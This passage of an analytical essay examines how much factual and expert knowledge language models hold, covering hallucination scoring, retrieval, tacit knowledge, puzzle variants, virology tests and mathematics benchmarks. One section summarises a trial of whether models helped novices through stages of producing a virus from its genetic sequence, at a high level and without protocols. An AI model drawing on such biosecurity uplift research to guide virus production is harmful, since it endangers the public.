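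Developers still need a reason to train models to decline. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave some. They propose that each test should state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can then expect a score of

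*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers, which is more than the zero it gets for declining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure can expect −3 and should decline. (At *t* = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.)

At least one widely followed ranking has moved in this direction. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis gives 10 per cent of its weight to accuracy on a test of factual recall and 5 per cent to avoiding wrong answers on it. A model now scores lower for guessing wrong than for declining to answer. A model that gets half of the questions right and declines the rest would gain from one more guess only if it were more than 50 per cent sure of the answer.

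### What current models recall

The recall test in that index is AA-Omniscience, which covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics as a single field. Its overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

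When the test came out in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent. Days later Gemini 3 Pro beat them by 14 points and reached an overall score of 13, as reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The published rates imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

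| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 40 | 7 |

Gemini 3 Pro knew much more than the other two, but when it didn't know an answer, it nearly always gave a false one.

In a 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis's results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro was at 56, three points above its result at launch, so some of the apparent progress since then may come from changes in the test or the settings. The lowest hallucination rate was 17 per cent, for a version of Grok 4.20, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-5 a few months earlier. A model with a rate of 17 per cent declines about five out of six questions that it can't answer correctly. Newer models have come out since that edition. The totals average over all fields, so a model with a good total may still be weak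 in one field, and a lawyer or a doctor would need the figures for their own.

Size probably explains some of the differences in accuracy. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 may have led because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion weights. That is far below the 10¹⁵ in the 2022 projection, but the projection was based on different questions, so the comparison doesn't refute it.

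Another test, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), has 1,000 short factual questions and allows no search or other tools. When the test launched, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6 out of 100, on a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those attempted. Scores like these depend on both how much a model can recall and how readily it guesses. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, gave models the questions with no other instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has told every model not to abstain, and it has retired its earlier scores, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page.

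Epoch's rule rewards the guessing that Kalai and colleagues criticise. It is still a sensible way to compare what models have stored, but not how far to trust them.

A model can get a question on such a test wrong even when the fact was in its training text. In the recall part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), every answer is in Wikipedia, which models have almost certainly been trained on. The test also uses questions that many users care about and leaves out those that models found easy. The remaining errors are therefore about facts that were very likely in a model's training text, but that the model either didn't store or couldn't recall.

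### Looking the fact up

Retrieval removes the need for a model to see a fact many times in training, because a single document is enough if the system finds it. Kandpal and colleagues first tested the ideal case by giving the GPT-Neo models, an older open family, the Wikipedia paragraph that contained each answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts. This reversed the usual pattern, and the models did best on the rarest subjects, as people had.

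They then used a standard search method, which ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the question, to give the models three paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models still did better than without them at every level of rarity, and again improved most on rare facts, although the search worked slightly less well for rare subjects. Missing knowledge is therefore an early-stage limit for questions with a short answer in a searchable text, and developers removed much of it by adding search.

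Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that an ordinary benchmark still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

A harder problem is that retrieval needs a query. Every question in these experiments named its subject, which gave the system something to search for. A pharmacist can see two drug names on a prescription and recall, without looking for it, that the drugs shouldn't be combined. A system that lacks the fact may never search for it, unless its designers make it check every pair. Three retrieved paragraphs also leave out the many other facts that would make an expert doubt a claim in one of them. Retrieval can match or beat an expert's memory for isolated facts, but it does much less to replace the judgement an expert draws from having them all in mind at once.

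### Training on a field's own texts

Further pretraining continues the original training on the literature of one field. It can provide the exposures that the web doesn't, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest how. In one version of their experiment, another language model wrote 40 different biographies of each person, and they trained models on the whole set 25 times, for 1,000 exposures per person. The models stored nearly as much per weight as they did from the simpler biographies.

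This would be feasible for a single field. If its literature comes to 100 million tokens, 1,000 exposures take 100 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 15 trillion used to train a recent large model. Nobody could do the same for the whole web. The need for hundreds of repetitions looks like a limit of the method, since it comes from training by many small adjustments, but developers can work around it if they care enough about a field to rewrite its texts.

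Rewriting can also introduce errors. The model that rewrote the biographies sometimes invented details. In a made-up biography this only wastes capacity, but from a pharmacology text the new model would learn a falsehood.

The way developers add new facts also matters. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. The later increase may be because a model trained to output facts it hasn't learned also learns to answer when it doesn't know.

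Further pretraining should improve understanding more than retrieval does, because facts in the weights are available without a search. But the experiments here show only the first steps. Allen-Zhu and Li report that, after some extra training, models can use facts learned from varied text in simple operations, such as comparing two people's birth dates. Judging whether a surprising measurement is an error or a discovery requires far more, including some things that aren't in any text.

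### Learning after deployment

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If a chemist corrects a melting point in a conversation, the model can use the correction as long as it remains in the text the model is processing. Some products save notes and insert them into later conversations. This is retrieval from a private collection, and it has the same strengths and the same weakness as other retrieval, which is that the system has to find the right note when it is needed.

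Changing the weights after each correction would be closer to what a person does. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest why this is difficult with current training methods. One correction is one exposure in one wording, while their models needed about a hundred exposures to store even half of what they could hold. A developer could generate hundreds of paraphrases of the correction and train on those, but would first have to decide whether the chemist was right. Users are sometimes mistaken, and a few will try to plant falsehoods.

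The corrections most valuable to a specialist may also be unpublished results, and training shared weights on them raises the same worry as Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes drafts. Giving each laboratory separate weights would keep its results private, but each set would then learn only from that laboratory's corrections.

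## Expert knowledge that is not written down

Retrieval, rewriting and further pretraining can give a model more of a field's literature, but they add only what somebody has put in writing. Experts also know things they have never written down, including some they couldn't put into words if asked. Sociologists and philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example, but in science it includes knowing which of two rival laboratories to believe.

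### Talk first, papers later

In an April 2026 article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Collins and Thorne describe how science grows. New ideas begin with one person or a few, and most are useless. Specialists sort the good from the bad mainly by talking, in laboratories and at meetings, or by email once they have met. The surviving ideas are written down, informally at first and later in journals, until the field agrees on them. Researchers also learn from these conversations what to take seriously and what to ignore. A language model learns only from the written part, so it should be reliable on settled questions and weak on new ones, where there is little text and much of what matters is still only spoken.

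Their first example is a paper that physicists declined to read closely. Collins had sent it to a small group of specialists in gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in spacetime. The paper claimed that detectors that compare laser beams sent along airless tubes couldn't work well. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the specialists called it "professionally done". The specialists ignored it anyway because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the paper and journal seemed to cite a small circle of the same people. It also looked like another attack on relativity, a cause they considered long dead. Two of them acknowledged a small risk of overlooking a genuine insight.

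Several of these reasons can be checked partly against public records. A program with a scholarly database can look up an author's publications or spot a closed circle of citations. Collins and Thorne grant that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text alone, but they object that a rule based on what is common in print would reject every radical idea. Physicists respected Joseph Weber, so they considered his claim that his metal-bar detectors were vastly more sensitive than anyone had believed. This is a good objection to a rule that looks only at how common an idea is, but Weber's reputation was in print too. Collins and Thorne also did not test how any model would judge the fringe paper.

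The second example is the TEA laser, a carbon-dioxide laser driven by short pulses of high voltage. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. People who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode, and their lasers could work. The position mattered because it kept the connecting wire short. A longer wire has more inductance, which slows the capacitor's discharge and lengthens the pulse. Builders could succeed without knowing this, and written accounts explained it only later.

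Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people could write down but haven't. A model can learn any piece of it, such as the point about the wire, once somebody publishes it. But new pieces keep appearing as science advances, so a model trained on text is always behind by however long the writing takes. On this account, the delay is a limit of the method, even though each gap is temporary.

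Collins puts the physicists' sense of what to ignore in a different category, collective tacit knowledge, because it belongs to a community and changes as the community does. A newcomer who read a list of the reasons for rejecting one paper would still not know how to weigh those reasons when judging the next.

### What text carries without stating it

Knowledge can be absent from every sentence of a text and still be recoverable from the text as a whole. English speakers say "a lovely old green car" and never "a green old lovely car". Few of them could state the rule, but a model can learn it from sentences that follow it. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a system has no explicit rules but implicit ones cause its behaviour. (Davies himself denied that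 neural networks had it, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowledge that sides with Collins and Thorne about where the collective kind resides.)

Budding's claim about how a model holds what it has learned and Collins and Thorne's claim about what reaches the model could both be right. A model might absorb a field's unstated standards from thousands of its papers, for instance from whose results they mention, and still miss any standard that leaves no trace in print. Neither argument addresses how much of expert judgement leaves such a trace.

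Collins has since tested models on gravitational waves with two physicists, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, among others. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), the physicists marked GPT-5.1's answers to eleven questions about settled or well-examined matters, such as whether gravitational waves exist. Their 22 marks were all between 6 and 10 out of 10 and averaged 7.9. A panel of models did much worse on two unusual questions. One was about a "breathing" wave, which stretches and squeezes space equally in all directions at right angles to its path. Some models made suggestions that ignored how the detectors work, including the fact that they cannot be turned round.

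In the other prompt, the models were told that LIGO, the American detector, had found a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10, and were asked to write a journal article about it. Only one or two models flagged that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None flagged that LIGO couldn't have identified such a heavy black hole, because its signal would be too low in frequency to match the patterns LIGO uses to work out masses.

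The results fit Collins and Thorne's prediction, but they are weak evidence that the models failed because they lacked unwritten knowledge. The limit on neutron stars is in textbooks, and LIGO's published papers describe the range of masses it searches for. The prompt also presented the discovery as fact and asked for a write-up, so a model might have followed the instruction even if it could have recognized the error. Asking directly whether LIGO could have made such a detection would have distinguished a lack of knowledge from instruction-following.

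### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne's best-known experiment uses the old Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car and the others a goat each. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers a swap. The contestant's first choice still has a one in three chance of holding the car, since the host can always find a goat to reveal. The remaining box therefore has a two in three chance, and the contestant should swap.

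In late April 2025 they told 20 language models that a few survivors of an apocalypse had agreed to play this game, and asked whether the contestant should change boxes. All 20 advised changing. Several mentioned the apocalypse, but only as background or to say that it made no difference. None considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a two in three chance of holding one.

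The researchers then explained the original puzzle and its solution to people and asked them the same question. Fourteen replied. The researchers discarded four replies: a bare "yes", a "no" without an explanation, and two from people who disputed the solution to the original puzzle. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car. Six recommended keeping the first box, though two wrongly thought that the odds were even. One chose the goat already on show, and the other three said the answer depended on which prize the contestant wanted.

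The small numbers are not the main weakness. If none of the four discarded replies mentioned the value of a goat, the score would be ten out of 14 people against none of 20 models. That split would arise by chance about once in 130,000 times if every answer were independent. The models' answers weren't independent, since 14 of the 20 came from four developers, but the difference is still too large to put down to luck.

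A bigger problem is that the people had been briefed and the models had not. Someone who has just heard the answer to a puzzle, and then hears the puzzle again with an apocalypse added, will reasonably conclude that the apocalypse matters to the answer. For a fair comparison, the researchers should have briefed both groups or neither. The question is also ambiguous, because survivors who agree to play "the Monty Hall game" may well have agreed that the car is the prize. In that case, changing boxes is the right answer, and the models' only fault was that they didn't mention the other interpretation.

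The experiment also used only one prompt, and results from a similar puzzle show why that is risky. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a version of the question. With a short instruction to reason in set steps, the model recommended driving in all 100 attempts. When the same instruction was part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, it recommended driving in none of 20 attempts with one version of that prompt and in six of 20 with another. The model's weights, and everything it had learned from text, were the same each time.

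The apocalypse puzzle doesn't require tacit knowledge either. Novels and films about survivors often show empty petrol stations, and people can learn that goats give milk without joining a closed group. The models very likely had the relevant facts but didn't use them, because the wording matched a famous puzzle with a famous answer. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing and say that their own result could be described that way. In another of their examples, GPT-4o was asked about a dead cat put in a box with a radioactive isotope, and it answered that the cat had a 50 per cent chance of being alive a day later.

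Larger experiments support this explanation. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different answers. The best models solved almost all the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they gave the stock solution. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the car-wash mistake to the stated distance, which draws attention away from the unstated need to bring the car. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) found that hiding or contradicting the distance shifted the answers of all seven tested models towards driving. The apocalypse test is therefore decent evidence that models of early 2025 fell back on stock answers, but it provides little evidence about knowledge that passes only by word of mouth.

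### What could count against the prediction

Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of publication, because people would have discussed it in writing, or sooner if developers intervened. On their view, a later success would show that human writing had changed, not that models had become better at reasoning. But a later failure would also fit their view, since they could say that the puzzle was still too new, so no result on this one prompt can count against them.

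One result in Collins and Thorne's article is awkward for their argument. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall game were made of glass, and it still advised switching as if the contestant couldn't see the car. Later versions got this right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to discussion of Fraser's puzzle or to adjustments by developers. Collins then made up a version in which the doors were solid but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and they write that how it did so "remains a puzzle". They could answer that discussion of the glass doors had taught the model to look for clues to where the car is, but applying a lesson from one puzzle to another is much of what people mean by getting cleverer.

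The car-wash question is a second awkward case. Of the seven models in *The Model Says Walk*, six preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six. OpenAI released it in August 2025, apparently months before the question circulated, so it is unlikely to have learned this from discussion of the question. Even so, *The Model Says Walk* gives a reason not to credit it with understanding. Its preference still shifted with the distance much as the others' did, and the need for the car only made it favor driving more, without determining the answer.

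A fair test would give each generation of models a large new set of unpublished puzzles. Collins and Thorne's account implies that scores should stay low. If the scores rose steadily, written discussion of the puzzles couldn't be the reason.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the apocalypse prompt. The closest later experiment is in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), which tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one of its problems, three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a particular sheep that a billionaire has lost. The contestant wants the lost sheep. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, randomly opens one of the other doors that has a sheep behind it, revealing the ordinary sheep.

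Here the contestant should stay. If the first door hides the billionaire's sheep, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he reveals the ordinary one only half the time. The ordinary sheep can't be behind the first door, because the host has just shown it. The chance that the first door is right is therefore

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

Several models still advised switching, even though they were told explicitly which prize the contestant wants. On 20 counterintuitive problems, the models averaged 59 per cent, and the best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84 per cent. The average on 50 textbook exercises was 96 per cent. So stock answers were still a problem in mid-2026, although less for models that reason in steps. Avena and colleagues chose problems that are known to fool people, but didn't test any people on them for comparison.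 One round of tests also can't show whether models are improving.

### Practical knowledge in written tests

Biologists have tested practical knowledge much more directly. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and others, 2025) asks about problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists, even in their own specialities. The experts' scores were low, averaging 21.1 per cent on the questions without images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

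Virologists can score low on this test even if they are usually right about their own work, because each question has between four and ten statements and they must pick out all the true ones. On a question with six statements, somebody who judges each correctly 77 per cent of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 0.77⁶ = 21 per cent of the time. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Excluding colleagues matters a good deal here. If Collins and Thorne are right that expertise belongs to groups, a virologist who can't consult her colleagues has lost part of hers.

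The scores are still hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't acquire most practical knowledge. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that even a downloadable model built for programming did about as well as the experts. Much of the craft of virology must therefore be in the literature, or follow from what is there. But someone had to write each test question and its answer key, so the test covers only knowledge that an expert could put into words. At most it samples the relational kind, and it can't test manual skill.

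### Novices at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their biology safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone through five tasks that represent stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no teacher or written procedures.

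The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

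So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they got, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. So they afterwards pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that a language model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The most likely reading is that models give a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

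Results on written work were very different. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology questions and computer tasks, some lasting many hours, and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models dated from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, and some were the same, so newer technology can't explain the difference. But the two figures measure different things, and the written study had only 57 participants.

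### Why the two come apart

Before a laboratory problem becomes an exam question, an expert has noticed that something is wrong, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms. A beginner looking down a microscope may see nothing worth asking about. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the gap, and add that beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete. In the written study, models working alone often beat novices who were using models, so the novices were not getting the answers the models could produce.

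Some steps also depend on manual skill or visual judgment, such as working without contaminating a sample or seeing whether cells are healthy. Even with good advice on every other step, people can't complete the whole sequence more often than they complete these steps. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Beginners seem to learn more about such techniques from watching someone than from reading a description.

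Yet the trial only partly supports the sociologists. The cell task was supposed to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without a language model managed it using public sources and practice. The models' worst failures involved ordinary written knowledge. For the task of assembling pieces of DNA, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues expect specialised systems to make fewer of these errors.

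The subject of the trial also matters, because Collins and Thorne give molecular biology as an example of a "hypernormal" science, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress means solving set puzzles. They think machines could contribute at the frontier of such a science, even though all research relies on some tacit knowledge. Mathematics also has settled rules, so this exception helps them explain results like the Navier–Stokes proof, which internet discussions can't have supplied in full. But they write that wherever computers generate new expert knowledge, the field "must be close to being hypernormal". Unless someone specifies in advance which fields qualify, every success by a computer will count as confirming their view.

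### Recordings, logs and membership

Developers could try to give models access to the conversations between specialists that they now lack. Training text already includes transcripts of online videos, but public lectures leave out most of what specialists say to each other about a doubtful result. Collins and Thorne accept that models can now handle speech, and that access to it could give them more of the tacit knowledge they lack. They imagine placing a model in a community of physicists to learn as Collins did, so they aren't claiming a limit in principle.

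Collins's career is good evidence for this concession. He is not a physicist, but after decades among gravitational-wave researchers he has twice passed tests in which judges compared his answers with theirs. He learned mostly by talking to them, without doing their research. Collins and Thorne say that he still lacks something a model would also lack, an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. In their view, people learn from talk because they encounter it in a structured order, within groups that decide whom to admit. It is still unclear whether a learner needs only a recording or has to join in and be corrected. If correction is essential, sitting in on meetings would not be enough for a model whose weights stay fixed.

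Some evidence suggests that models can learn unwritten expertise from recordings. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) gave models transcripts of expert and novice tutors and asked them to write out the principles behind the experts' replies. Models that followed these principles generally wrote better replies than they did without them, and better than the experts' own. A weaker model gained nothing. The finding fits Budding's point that behaviour can reveal rules nobody has stated. But tutoring is an easier case than a new kind of laser, because it is old and well documented, and a tutor's replies are already in words.

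Laboratory logs would have a different weakness, because they omit details that nobody thought mattered. In the laser's early days, a notebook would probably not have recorded where the capacitor stood. A camera would have recorded it, along with thousands of irrelevant details. Suppose that 12 laboratories had filmed their attempts. A detail that varied at random between them would match the pattern of successes and failures exactly once in 2¹² = 4,096 cases, so among several thousand details one or two would probably match by luck. To pick the capacitor from the details that matched, a model would need to know about inductance, which physics textbooks cover. Written knowledge could therefore help to recover unwritten knowledge, if somebody had made the recordings.

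Collins and Thorne call the addition of speech a dangerous development. Scientific groups control who takes part in their discussions, and Collins and Thorne fear that a model that learns from everyone's speech would have no such protection against cranks and conspiracy theories. Their objection is strong against a public model that learns from all its users, but weaker against a research group that records its own meetings and lets a private system search them, because the group still controls who takes part. Letting a commercial model learn from such meetings would be harder because it raises the same worry about unpublished results as Buckmaster's drafts did.

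## How deep expert knowledge now goes

People who call a model's specialist knowledge shallow usually mean that it can repeat a field's vocabulary but can't do the field's work. Researchers have tested this with exam questions that experts could already answer and, more recently, with problems that nobody had solved.

### Three exams

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions of GPQA, a test they intended to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent right, with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Blind guessing would get 25 per cent. Experts who had a doctorate in the field, or were working towards one, got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes that came to light afterwards.

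Model scores usually refer to GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions. GPT-4 got 39 per cent of them right when the test came out. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so 39 per cent corresponds to knowing about 19 per cent. By early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put leading systems at or above expert level on tests of graduate science. The experts' 65 per cent is for the full set, so it is only loosely comparable with scores on Diamond, which includes only questions that both experts who tried them got right and most non-experts got wrong.

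The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created a broader and harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, from 2,500 questions by specialists in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that leading models often scored below 10 per cent in early 2025, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had passed 40 per cent by June 2026. The early scores were low partly because the organisers had rejected questions that the models of the time could answer. Jedlička reports that the newer scores are still below those of human experts, but this means a different expert for each subject, since nobody could answer the whole exam.

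FrontierMath consists of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, each with a definite answer. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 unpublished ones (13 per cent), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set, on which Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88 per cent, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Tier 4 has no standard human score for comparison, and a typical professor could attempt only the few problems near her field.

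### What a high score leaves open

Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together about 42 per cent of the collection. Scores rose across the board afterwards, so repairing the test accounts for part of the improvement on Tier 4, but it can't account for much. Even if 42 per cent of Tier 4 problems had been faulty and impossible to get right, a model that solved 5 per cent of the old set would have solved only 5/58, or about 9 per cent, of the sound problems.

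Wrong answers in the key can also expose leakage. If one answer in ten is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90 per cent. A model that scores 98 per cent on the same test was probably trained on the key.

The three tests differ in how well they keep their questions out of training data. The answers to GPQA's questions are hard to look up, but anyone can download the set, and copies can end up in training text. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a private set, so its organisers can check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public ones. Epoch keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private, but OpenAI, which paid for it, has had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which means it failed only about one problem. If Epoch kept the same division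 when it corrected the set, Astra must have solved nearly all the withheld problems too.

Even a clean test shows only that a model can answer questions of a certain kind. An exam question is known to have an answer, and a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When OpenAI tried ten research problems that required full proofs, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

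Deep knowledge of one subject is also weak evidence that a model knows others well. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 87 per cent on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, while GPT-5.5 scored only 57 per cent on the AA-Omniscience recall test.

### Problems that nobody had solved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a new test made up of 68 open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, went through the 652 that were still open in August 2026 and chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting. Any solution also had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The label "open" is therefore more reliable here than it was for the ten problems in Kevin Weil's deleted post.

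A model has to prove or disprove each of the 68 statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Nobody knew a solution to any of the statements in August, and the training data of every model tested so far ended in June or earlier (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026), so the models can't have copied a published proof.

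In the official run, each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives these details:

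| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the first two problems every time. The other three cost more than $300 per solution, so even a successful attempt exceeded the official budget. It failed in all 172 attempts on the remaining problems.

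Requiring proofs in Lean may hide some mathematical successes. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, the written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model could therefore find the right idea for one of the 68 problems but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

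By 29 October people or machines had solved 17 of the 68. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, or about 9 per cent. That figure isn't comparable with Epoch's 3 per cent, because OpenAI chose its own problems, decided which results were worth publishing and did not require a Lean proof for each.

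*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs. The average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, though OpenAI says that some of the most famous results did not come from its standard procedure.

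A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI had repaired 14 more manuscripts by 10 October. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. Still, at least 17 manuscripts had errors, and there may be more because hardly anyone had read the rest.

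The manuscripts also depend on one another. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed either.

Checking was still far from complete in late November. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT is concerned about the majority without Lean proofs. He expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. One of the best-known claims, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, remained unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said it had simplified his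 own work, but he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 722 have been verified by outsiders.

### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the code states the intended theorem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out.

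A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. The volunteers compiled the code, used two independent tools to confirm that it proved exactly that statement, and ran the proof through several separate checkers. The result also confirms a claim in one of the manuscripts OpenAI released, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, because the hypothesis says every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2.

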